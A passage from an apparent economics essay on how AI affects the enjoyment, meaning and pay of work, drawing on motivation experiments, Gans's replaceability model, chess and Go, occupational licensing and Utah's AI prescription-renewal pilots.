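| Community | belonging and meeting people | 23% | 17% |
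| Status-driven | recognition from others | 17% | 17% |

These differences are smaller than one would expect from the labels. Among workers who accepted some offer to quit, intrinsic workers wanted only 1.85 percent of salary more than transactional ones, after adjusting for income, occupation, country and other characteristics. On a salary of $60,000, that is $1,110 a year. This understates the gap because it leaves out everyone who refused every offer. Including them raises it to between 4.6 and 5.8 percent of salary, or about $2,700 to $3,500. Profiles and all the other characteristics together explain only about 5 percent of the variation in the incomes people accepted.

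One reason may be that the profiles are crude. Nearly a third of the classified workers gave their top score to more than one category, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those categories fewer people rate that highly. Many "intrinsic" workers therefore rated pay just as highly as purpose. The intrinsic profile also combines learning, purpose and service to society, but includes no question about whether people enjoy doing the work themselves, so Maya and a colleague who would gladly press the button could both have this profile.

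Some people who would quit their jobs still want to work. Status-driven workers asked for the least money to leave, but 55 percent of them would use the guaranteed income to look for another job or start a business. Some workers who refused the offer may have expected their salaries to rise, which would make an income fixed at today's salary a bad deal. Jacobs argues this cannot be the main explanation, because workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least.

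Researchers can use surveys like this one to hold everything else constant, ask about exchanges that nobody offers, and show how widely people differ. But the choices are hypothetical, and none of the people who refused 120 percent of their salary gave up any money. Stern's biologists had real offers, though only a few each, and the Danish workers had done both of the jobs they compared. Jacobs's workers had to imagine a life that most of them had never tried. People would have similar trouble predicting how they would feel about supervising an AI system instead of doing the work, so it is better to observe them after they have used one.

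### Whether pay crowds out enjoyment

The calculations so far add pay and enjoyment as if neither affected the other. Many psychologists believe that pay can reduce enjoyment. In an experiment published in 1971, Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles and then stopped paying them. They then spent less of their free time on the puzzles, relative to students he had never paid. Deci and later researchers argue that a reward can make people feel controlled, so they come to see the activity as something they do for money. Sauermann and Cohen note that this "crowding out" of intrinsic motivation could even reduce total effort.

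Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce challenged this in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (2022). People who expect pay and don't get it may do less because they are disappointed, and an experimenter could mistake this for a loss of interest. The paper's field experiment did not support crowding out.

Even if crowding out is real, it gives little reason to expect that people will enjoy their work more when AI lowers their pay. In Deci's experiment, interest was low after the payments stopped, so removing the money did not restore it. Deci also paid students for each puzzle, which they could easily see as a form of control, whereas a monthly salary is less closely tied to any one task. Sauermann and Cohen also mention research suggesting that some rewards support motivation by confirming that an idea is good.

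Falling pay could make people in a profession love the work less, and this is at least as plausible as the opposite effect. They may see a pay cut as a sign that others no longer value what they do, and so lose recognition as well as money. The vocation argument is about who stays in the profession, so it does not depend on lower pay making anyone love the work more.

### Enjoyment after help from AI

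In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did office tasks, such as writing an email or a performance review. Some did a first task with ChatGPT's help and a second one alone, while others worked without AI throughout.

People did better work on a first task with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to a second task they did alone. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), people who switched from AI to working alone felt more in control but less interested and more bored. Fortune (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent and boredom rose by 20 percent.

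These figures describe how people feel about working without AI after they have used it. They don't show that work with AI is dull. A task may seem tedious to someone who has just watched AI do a similar one in seconds. That contrast would be rare in a job where AI is always available, but common in one that alternates between working with and without it, for example if AI writes the first draft and a person must handle the difficult exceptions alone. The experiments were also short, and they included tasks that few people choose a career for, such as writing performance reviews.

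*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. One group could ask an AI assistant for the answers to the first fifteen problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. On those three, they did worse and persisted less than people who had worked alone from the start. They may have enjoyed the problems less, practised less, or resented losing the assistant. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

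*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in Britain and the United States. Participants reported less intrinsic motivation and less positive feeling about creative work they had done with AI than about work they had done alone, and more guilt, shame and disgust. They also felt that the assisted work was less authentically theirs. Differences in effort or quality didn't fully explain this. It was associated with a sense that they had put less of their love into the work, which is close to the craft motive. The effect is likely to be strongest in creative work, since people often use it to express themselves. An engineer fixing a billing system may care less about whether the work reflects their personality.

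Other research finds that AI can increase motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which university students were more motivated with AI-assisted than with conventional teaching. Quick help and feedback can make a hard subject feel manageable, and people tend to enjoy things they feel able to do.

The results may differ because of what the help replaces. A student who is stuck gains a sense of competence when AI explains the next step, while a writer who could have produced the draft alone loses the part of the job that used their skill. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* supports this explanation. Writers who had only a passive role in the early, creative stage could be less satisfied and produce worse work, and the better writers may suffer most from losing an active role. Carson and colleagues also cite research in which experts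 lost more of their feeling of ownership than novices did when they used AI.

If this holds in the professions, AI will tend to make work more enjoyable for newcomers and less enjoyable for the people who are best at it. Employers would have some control over this, because they can have people write the first draft and AI check it, or the reverse. The output may be similar, but people keep the part that takes the most skill only if they write the draft.

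### AI and the satisfying tasks

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared how satisfying and meaningful workers find 417 occupations with two estimates of how automatable those occupations are. In the 2013 estimates, less satisfying jobs were more automatable. In the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, this relationship was weaker or even reversed.

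Part of the change may come from differences in what the estimates measure. The 2013 figures are estimates of how likely it is that computers could take over a whole occupation. In the 2023 figures, a task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, which can help the person doing it. Comparing whole occupations also can't show which tasks are exposed. For example, a teacher's job may be highly exposed because it includes lesson planning and marking, but still be satisfying because the teacher enjoys working with the children.

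In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tasks. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, then used a language model to estimate ratings for 10,131 tasks. They measured exposure to AI with an index based on AI patents. Among tasks done on a computer, the more exposed ones scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building. The enjoyable but exposed tasks were common in computing, mathematics and engineering, and the less exposed social tasks were common in healthcare and education.

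The evidence is stronger for happiness and freedom than for creativity. When Ranjit and colleagues used only people's ratings, six of the seven differences remained, but the difference in creativity disappeared. The model's ratings also warrant some caution. Adding them to the human ratings raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.108, but adding the same ratings in shuffled order raised it by 0.079. Most of the apparent gain was therefore a statistical effect, although the real ratings did significantly better than the shuffled ones.

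AI may only assist with the enjoyable tasks that are exposed to it, but if it takes them over, it will probably do so at most employers in a profession at about the same time. Stern's biologists could accept a lower salary at another employer in return for more freedom, but an engineer who misses writing code can't make a similar trade if no employer pays people to write it by hand. Employers in the profession would then not need to compete by offering the enjoyable tasks, and would have to raise pay only if enough people would otherwise leave for a different occupation.

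## Whether work loses value when a machine could do it

AI can make a job less enjoyable by taking over the tasks people enjoy most. It might also make a job less satisfying without doing any of the work, because the worker knows a machine could do it.

Replaceability is the degree to which work would get done equally well without the person doing it. Suppose Elena translates safety manuals for factories. The manuals prevent injuries, so her work is useful. If nobody else could translate them, she also makes a large difference. If a machine could translate them just as well, the manuals still prevent injuries, but they would have prevented just as many without her. She may or may not enjoy translating in either case.

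Survey researchers can ask separately whether work is useful and whether the worker makes a difference. Ranjit and colleagues asked whether a task contributes to the organisation's goals and, in a separate question, whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. The second question is ambiguous because some people will imagine the task left undone and others will imagine a colleague taking over.

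### A machine that nobody uses

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. In the model, a machine that can do the task reduces that difference even if nobody uses the machine, but the work remains just as useful.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gans. Elena's outside option is worth 100. She values being useful at 10 and making a difference at 15, and is otherwise indifferent to the work, so she will do it for 75. A developer then demonstrates a machine that translates as well as she does. Elena still values being useful at 10, but she no longer feels that she makes a difference, so she now needs 90, and her employer has to pay 15 more for the same job.

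Suppose the machine costs 80 to run. It could not compete with Elena at 75, but it is cheaper than Elena at 90. The employer will pay up to 90 for machine translation, so the developer can charge a fee of up to 10 on top of the running cost. If the employer pays the full fee and Elena moves to her outside option, the result is:

| | Before | After | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's cost | 75 | 90 | −15 |
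| Developer's fee | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Elena's pay plus nonmonetary value | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone together | | | −5 |

The developer profits even though the three of them together are worse off. Gans explains that the developer sets the fee by comparing the machine with the human alternative that remains after the invention, so the fee includes the value of the meaning that the invention removed. Here, the fee of 10 is the 15 that Elena lost minus the 5 by which the machine was originally too expensive. If the machine costs 4 to develop, the developer still makes a profit of 6, and the total loss rises to 9.

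In Gans's model, publicity about a machine weakens the human alternative, so a developer may gain by demonstrating the machine publicly before licensing it. Publicity alone does not improve the output, whereas better technical quality does.

The incentive can also direct invention towards automating meaningful work. Suppose another job costs 88 to fill, and the person doing it already feels that they make no difference. If a machine for either job costs 80 to run, a developer can charge only 8 for automating that job but 10 for automating Elena's. The developer therefore has more reason to automate Elena's job, even though her wage is lower.

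Employers who never buy the machine can lose too. If another company's manuals are so complicated that the machine would cost 95 to run, the company keeps its translator but has to pay 90 instead of 75. Economists call this loss an externality because the developer has no reason to take it into account.

The example so far assumes that wages adjust fully. Suppose instead that Elena has a contract at 95 and her employer keeps her. Counting nonmonetary value, the job was worth 120 to her, 20 more than her outside option. Economists call this surplus a rent. After the demonstration the job is worth 105, so she stays and loses 15 without compensation. If her contract pays 85, her rent is only 10, and the demonstration lowers the job's value to 95. She would then leave unless the employer raised her pay to 90. If it does, she stays, bearing 10 of the loss while the employer bears 5. Incumbents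 on fixed contracts therefore bear the loss up to the size of their rent.

### Whether anyone was irreplaceable before

All of this depends on Elena having valued the difference she made at 15. She could have doubted that long before the machine existed. If she had resigned, her employer would probably have hired another translator, and the manuals would have come out a few weeks late. A worker who already knows she is replaceable loses little when a machine can do her job too. The effect should then be largest for people with rare skills, and for those who overestimate how hard they would be to replace.

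Many people value work even though someone else could do their job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. Presumably others could have done most of their jobs. In the survey for *What is Work For?*, 81 percent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs in the summer of 2026, when AI could already do many of the tasks involved. But satisfaction also depends on pay and colleagues, and a single survey can't show whether it has fallen.

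A machine may matter more than a colleague partly because a colleague's time is scarce. If Tom takes over Elena's manuals, he has to stop translating something else, so her work still makes a difference, though perhaps to a reader she will never hear of. A machine doesn't have to leave other work undone if people can run as many copies of it as they want. Running it still costs 80 in computing power, so Elena saves that amount by working. She may find this saving a poor substitute for preventing injuries, and it shrinks as computing gets cheaper.

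A machine can also replace a whole profession at once. Any one translator may be dispensable, but if they all stopped, there would be no translated manuals. Someone who is proud to belong to a profession that people need loses nothing when a new colleague arrives, but may lose a lot when a machine can do everyone's work. On the other hand, few runners are ashamed of being slower than a car, and losing out to a colleague can likewise hurt more than losing out to a machine, because a colleague is a fair comparison.

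A more basic objection is that people may care about what they did, not what would have happened otherwise. A lifeguard who pulls a swimmer out of the water has saved a life, even if a second lifeguard was ready to jump in. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, summarise work by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm on achievement. Full automation almost certainly reduces the sense of achievement from a task, while the effect of partial automation depends on how much the worker still contributes and how much autonomy they keep. If achievement is what matters, Elena loses nothing when the machine goes unused, because she still translates every page. Gans's model implies that she loses something as soon as she believes the machine could do it.

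Researchers could test this by telling only some workers about a machine that can do their job, while leaving the job unchanged. If the informed workers asked for more pay to stay, that would support Gans. But they might also ask for less because they expect the machine to reduce their alternatives, so the researchers would have to measure that belief separately.

*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common response to worries about meaning, which is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. This may comfort Elena, but it doesn't help her employer, because if she can feel needed by volunteering at a hospital, she has less reason to accept low pay for translating.

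### Chess and Go after machines won

Chess and Go are the clearest cases of people continuing an activity after machines surpassed them. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For some years, strong players could still improve on a computer's judgement, but they no longer can. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) gives the highest human rating ever reached as 2882 and the estimated rating of the best program as 3642. By the standard formula, a player rated 760 points lower can expect about one point from eighty games. The comparison is rough because people and programs get their ratings by playing in separate groups.

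Chess has nevertheless grown. Anicker describes new tournaments, larger prize funds and a much bigger audience. Broadcasts show a bar with the computer's evaluation of the position, so viewers who could not follow a grandmaster's game on their own can see when someone has blundered. Some professionals seem to earn more from streaming than from winning, and one elite player said he "would not play" if he couldn't make videos about his games. By contrast, *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay by a former Go teacher, puts the live audience for the yearly computer chess championship at a few hundred people at most.

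Online platforms and faster formats also contributed to this growth, so Anicker's study can't show how much of it is due to AI. The study doesn't show what an ordinary professional earns either. Kwon Jun-young (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* that the Go player Shin Jin-seo has won 11 billion won in career prize money, a Korean record. So it is still possible to get rich playing Go, but average incomes could have fallen.

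The evidence on whether AI has made Go players more skilled is mixed. Sukwoong Choi, Namil Kim and colleagues (2021) compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 Go professionals with a program's preferred moves, and found that the quality of play improved significantly after such programs became publicly available. The former Go teacher argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still copy openings they have memorised. If so, players have learned the program's moves without getting better at finding good moves themselves. Lee Sedol, the Korean champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, said in a lecture reported by Seoul Shinmun (2026) that AI had widened the gap between players because the top players use it better.

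Players don't always want to make their own moves, either. The teacher estimates that half the students at one online Go school secretly used AI in at least one practice game and that a tenth did so habitually, although there were no prizes or ratings to win. Some were curious or lazy, and others wanted to protect their image. They often felt that they were still in control of the game. Even people who choose an activity for its own sake may therefore let AI do the skilled work when it is easy to do so.

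### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee retired in November 2019. He said AI had made him realise that he was not at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He had seen Go as an art form that expressed a player's personality, and in a later interview he said, "I could no longer enjoy the game" (The Star, *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). A dispute with the Korean Go association also influenced his decision to retire, according to Gizmodo.

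Lee's case suggests that being less skilled than a machine can feel different from being less skilled than a colleague. One rating list placed him fourth in January 2016, before the match, according to a comment on the former Go teacher's essay. He could still hope to overtake the three people above him, but he saw no hope of overtaking a machine.

Lee's case fits Gans's model less well. AlphaGo could not enter a human tournament and win it in his place, so his victories depended on him as much as ever. The losses he describes are closer to recognition, craft and the chance to discover something new about the game. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he asks in his memoir what role a professional has in a game with a predetermined answer. If he saw the search for the best move as part of his work, a machine did make him replaceable in that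 part.

Other players reacted differently. Lee's older brother is still a professional and trains with AI. The Decoder notes that Kasparov and the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen find chess programs instructive. In 2026 Shin beat the program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes in *Go Lives* as roughly equivalent to one extra move at the start. Lee's retirement is therefore weak evidence of how many people would leave a profession after machines surpassed them, though it shows that someone with great talent and a good income may do so.

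### Contests and results

Chess players keep their audience because spectators want to watch people compete, so even a program that plays far better can't replace them. *What Will Remain for People to Do* uses the term "preference limits" for tasks that people would rather have a human do.

Most customers for translations, software and diagnoses want a good result. Anicker points out that an accurate diagnosis matters more in radiology than whether we can identify with the person who made it. If a machine's result is as good, the employer has no audience to lose by using it. Chess and Go show that many people can still enjoy doing something a machine does better, but they give little reason to expect buyers who only want the result to pay people for it. Mathematics is a harder case because others can use a proof, but many mathematicians also want to find proofs themselves.

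Jobs can also combine the two. A patient may want the most accurate reading of a scan and still prefer to hear the news from a doctor. If AI takes over the reading, the doctor is still hard to replace in the conversation, which suits someone who went into medicine to help people better than someone who loved working out the diagnosis.

Skill is also much harder to measure in most jobs than in chess, where anyone who doubts a program can play against it. More than 200 million people watched AlphaGo beat Lee at Go, and the score was hard to dispute. Anicker expects people in fields such as software development and journalism to resist AI for longer, because they can point to its weaknesses and redefine good work around what humans contribute. If Gans is right that a credible alternative is enough to reduce the meaning of work, disputes over how good AI is may also protect people's satisfaction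 for a while, even where the machine is already better.

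## Licences to practise

If the law reserves a task for people with an occupational licence, a machine can't replace them, even if everyone agrees it does the task better. In the United States, state and federal laws let only licensed medical professionals prescribe drugs, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Other credentials help people get work but don't forbid anyone else to do it.

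| Credential | What the holder gets | What other people may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | proof of having completed a course | claim to have the degree |
| Voluntary certificate | proof of having met a private body's standard | claim to have the certificate |
| Academic post | a salary and usually time for research | draw that salary, though they may do the same research |
| Licence | permission to do the work | the work itself |

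In practice, a certificate can be almost as necessary as a licence. An American doctor with a state licence may legally practise cardiology without a certificate from the specialty's board, but many hospitals won't employ a cardiologist without one.

### How a licence changes pay and careers

Licence income is the part of earnings that comes from licensing's limit on the number of competitors. Suppose a doctor could earn 100 a year in another profession and needs another 30 a year to cover the fees and lost pay of medical training. If everyone who completed the training could practise, people would keep entering until doctors earned about 130. If the state admits so few that doctors earn 180, the extra 50 is licence income.

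The 30 only repays the cost of training, so it isn't licence income. A state can raise this cost by requiring more years of study than the work needs. If the state doesn't limit the number of doctors, that might push pay from 130 to 140, but doctors would be no better off, since the extra 10 would only repay the extra study. High pay in a licensed occupation therefore doesn't prove that its members gain from the licence.

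Training is a sunk cost for qualified doctors, so those in the example would stay until pay fell below 100, while school-leavers would lose interest below 130. Pay could therefore fall from 180 to 130 before either happened. Fewer people would apply as pay fell, but the number of new doctors would not change as long as there were more applicants than places.

The most important effect of a licence for AI is that it reserves tasks for the people who hold it. If a doctor must sign every diagnosis, a hospital can't use a diagnostic program without also paying a doctor, whereas a limit on the number of medical students doesn't stop the hospital from using the program.

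### Protecting patients and limiting competition

The usual argument for medical licences is that patients can't judge a doctor's skill, even after treatment, because many people recover or die whatever the doctor does. Good doctors therefore can't charge more than bad ones, and have less reason to train for years. Licences set a minimum standard that keeps out the worst doctors.

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman replied that a certificate would give patients the same information and still let them choose someone cheaper. He saw medical licensing mainly as a way for doctors to limit their numbers. But an unconscious patient can't compare certificates, and some bad prescriptions, such as needless antibiotics, harm people who never chose the doctor.

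Evidence supports both views. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) studied states that let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, do more without a doctor's supervision. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 percent, and the study found no sign that they affected infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance.

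These results are compatible because many midwives in 1900 had no formal training, so a licence set a standard where there had been none, while the rules on nurse practitioners restricted people who had already met one. Infant deaths are also a crude measure of the quality of check-ups, so the study could have missed smaller harms. A licence probably protects the public less when the unlicensed alternative is better, and a capable AI system improves that alternative.

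### What a licence is worth

Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that licensed American workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without a licence. Workers with government certificates had a much smaller pay advantage. As with Stern's biologists, the comparison could mislead, because people who get a licence may be more able in ways a survey doesn't record.

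*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares states that license an occupation with states that don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment, but the higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of what workers spent on the required training. Customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offset about 80 percent of the rise in prices, which suggests that quality improved somewhat. On average, both workers and customers were still worse off. These estimates can't cover doctors, since every state licenses them.

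For doctors, the best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where medical schools long used lotteries to choose among applicants. Better school grades improved the odds, but among applicants with similar grades, chance alone decided who got in. Winners were on average no more able or devoted than losers with similar grades, so later differences in pay between the two groups must come from winning.

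Applicants who lost the medical school lottery could apply again, and some of them became doctors too. Suppose 90 of every 100 winners and 40 of every 100 losers become doctors, and winners earn 10 units more on average. Winning then produces 50 extra doctors per 100 people, so those 50 must earn an average of 20 units more to account for the difference. *The Returns to Medical School* (Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this and finds that in every year after graduation, doctors earned at least 20 percent more than they would have in their next-best occupation. Twenty-two years after the lottery, the difference was almost 50 percent. Longer hours and extra training explained only a small part of it.

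Some of this difference might compensate for night shifts and stress. But medical schools had more applicants than places, and the applicants presumably knew about the night shifts, so the places could have been filled at lower pay. *Do Dutch Dentists Extract Monopoly Rents?* (2019), a similar study by the same researchers, found a gain of around €50,000 a year in most years after graduation and attributed it to the limited supply of dentists. Both studies measure only pay, so they leave out any enjoyment of the work that the losers missed.

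American doctors' pay is harder to divide in this way because no lottery decides who becomes a doctor. Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues used tax records to measure total pay in *Who Values Human Capitalists' Human Capital?* (2023). Doctors earned an average of $350,000 in 2017, and about a quarter of this was business income, which surveys tend to undercount. Their earnings made up 8.6 percent of national spending on health care, so cutting every doctor's pay by 20 percent would reduce that spending by less than 2 percent. They also found that earnings affect which specialty young doctors choose.

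### How residency places limit the number of doctors

After medical school, American doctors train for three years or more in a hospital post called a residency. States won't license them to practise independently until they have done at least some of this training, and with few exceptions the same rule applies to doctors who trained abroad. The number of residency places therefore limits the number of new doctors.

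Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays hospitals much of the cost of training residents. In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would pay for at each existing teaching hospital at roughly the 1996 level. Congress has since added 1,200 places. Many hospitals also train extra residents at their own expense, so the total has grown despite the cap.

Suppose 80 graduates of American medical schools and 50 doctors trained abroad apply for 100 residency places. If the medical schools produce 20 more graduates, there will still be only 100 new doctors, and the extra graduates will mostly take places from doctors trained abroad. In 2025 about 52,000 people registered for the national system that assigns residencies, which had about 43,000 places, and most American graduates got a place.

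Raising the limit would help only slowly. An opinion piece from Penn LDI (2026), a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites projections that the United States will be short of tens of thousands of doctors over the next decade. It says new medical school and residency places would take years to make a real difference, and presents AI as a faster way to ease the shortage.

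### When a doctor must sign every scan

Suppose 20 self-employed doctors in a city each read 50 scans a day, 1,000 in total, and get $20 a scan. An AI program that costs $2 a scan lets each doctor read 100 a day, but a doctor must still sign every report. The table shows what one doctor earns after paying for the program, and what the insurer pays for a scan.

| Situation | Scans per doctor | Doctor's earnings | Insurer's cost per scan |
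|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Same fee, twice as many scans to read | 100 | $1,800 | $20 |
| Same fee, no extra scans | 50 | $900 for half a day's work | $20 |
| Half the fee, twice as many scans to read | 100 | $800 | $10 |
| Half the fee, no extra scans | 50 | $400 for half a day's work | $10 |
| No signature required | 0 | nothing from these scans | $2 or more |

If the fee stays the same and enough patients are waiting, each doctor gains $800 a day, patients get twice as many scans and the insurer's total bill doubles. If there are no extra scans to read, the 20 doctors can share the work and go home at lunchtime, or ten of them can read everything and earn $1,800 each while the other ten have no work. The licence guarantees that a doctor will sign each scan, but not that as many doctors will have work as before.

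The company that makes the program may take much of the gain. A doctor with a full day of scans is better off with the program as long as it costs less than $10 a scan, so a company without competitors could charge almost that much.

The insurer gains the most if it halves the fee. A doctor then earns $800 for a full day, down from $1,000 before AI, and would need a fee of $12 to make up the difference. But a doctor who refused to use the program would earn only $500, from 50 scans at the lower fee. Such fee cuts need no change in the licence, and Medicare has already begun to lower many fees on the assumption that doctors become more efficient.

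If the law stops requiring a doctor's signature, doctors lose the licence income from reading scans, so they have more reason to defend that requirement than to resist the program. Without the requirement, the insurer pays about $2 a scan where several AI companies compete, but a single company could charge nearly as much as the doctors would.

Many doctors are employed by hospitals, which receive the fees for their work. Gottlieb and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the revenue from higher Medicare fees reaches doctors as personal income. If the same share applies to lost fees, a hospital that loses $1,000 a day would pass on only about $250 of that to the doctor.

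### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah has begun to test how far it can relax the requirement for a clinician's signature on prescriptions. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country in which AI legally takes part in decisions about renewals. A 2024 state law allows officials to waive rules for one company at a time while they collect evidence, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox.

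A patient confirms their identity online and answers the chatbot's questions about their medicines and health. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it or passes the patient to a doctor. The system started with 191 drugs and may not prescribe controlled substances, change a dose or start a new treatment.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of medical review for prescription renewals. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

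On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each prescription renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

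The state refused the next day. It said that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that the system included questions about side effects and interactions, and that the board's role was advisory. It also invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

Even if the letter is meant to protect doctors' income, the board could still be right about safety, and the company has a financial interest too. Doctors probably have little to lose from renewals alone, which the state describes as a large part of the daily administrative load, though some renewals do bring patients in for a paid visit. The precedent could cost doctors more.

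Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Of every 1,000 refill requests, the AI recommended about 720 for renewal. The first doctor to review these agreed with about 655, and either that doctor or a second one agreed with about 698. The AI referred the other 280 requests to a doctor, who judged about 87 of the referrals overcautious.

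These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The doctors work for Doctronic, and the sample was small. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, says that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

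In a letter to the state, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued oversight by doctors. The state did not suspend the programme, but it formed a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs. It also made the second phase harder to reach by requiring 250 renewals in each group of drugs instead of 250 in total. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

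In October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots. In one, an app from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne creams, at a starting price of $4.99 a month. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two doctors must approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. The app will then prescribe directly to up to 500 patients, with a doctor reviewing every case afterwards. After that, a doctor will check 10 percent of prescriptions each month. To move to each new stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious harm to patients and the state's written approval.

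State permission may not be enough. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke says that a state can waive only its own rules, and that federal law might treat the app as a medical device that needs approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

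Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every prescription still goes out under the licence of a doctor, who either approves it or sets the rules that the AI follows. This arrangement falls between the last two rows of the scan example. If only one scan in ten has to be checked, a doctor who can read 100 scans a day can oversee all 1,000 in the city. The law still requires a licensed doctor, but the city needs only one instead of ten.

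### Proposals to license AI

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, sees the Utah programme as "giving something that is not human a medical license". The state disagrees because its agreement covers one product and the state can end it at any time. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI to meet standards like those for doctors.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Bressman, Shachar and colleagues and summarised by Penn LDI, sets out how an AI system could be licensed to practise medicine. The system would first pass tests in the tasks it is meant to do, then work under supervision at approved health centres, as a resident does. Its licence would list the tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could suspend it or require changes.

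Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel make a similar proposal for more independent systems in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of an AI for a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. It might then get a licence to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. This licence would allow less than Nolla hopes to do in Utah. A new federal office would grant the licences and renew them every year or two.

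Bergman argues that AI tools for existing doctors can't end the shortage, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients they can see. Only systems that handle some care themselves would expand capacity. A licence for such a system could protect patients without limiting supply as a doctor's licence does. A residency place produces one doctor, but a company can run as many copies of a licensed system as it has computers for, even if each clinic has to test it first. Doctors would then lose their licence income from the tasks the system was licensed to do. If only two companies can afford the testing, they may earn licence income instead. Emanuel told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) that there will "absolutely" be some displacement of doctors.

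One difficulty is who should pay when the AI is wrong. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for riskier tasks, and the developer liable as the system becomes more independent. In the city where one doctor checks a tenth of 1,000 scans a day, an error rate of one in 200 would mean five errors a day, and on most days the doctor's sample would contain none of them. Without insurance or high pay, few doctors would accept responsibility for the scans they hadn't checked, and part of the pay would be for taking the blame. Utah requires companies to insure themselves against claims over such errors.

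Liability gives developers, who are able to change the system, a reason to prevent its errors. But if liability depends on how independently the system works, a developer could avoid it by keeping a doctor nominally in charge.

Supervision may also get worse with time. Bressman warns of automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) and of doctors losing skills or never acquiring them. A doctor who has approved 5,000 correct renewals in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. If new doctors never do routine cases, they may not recognise a mistake in one.

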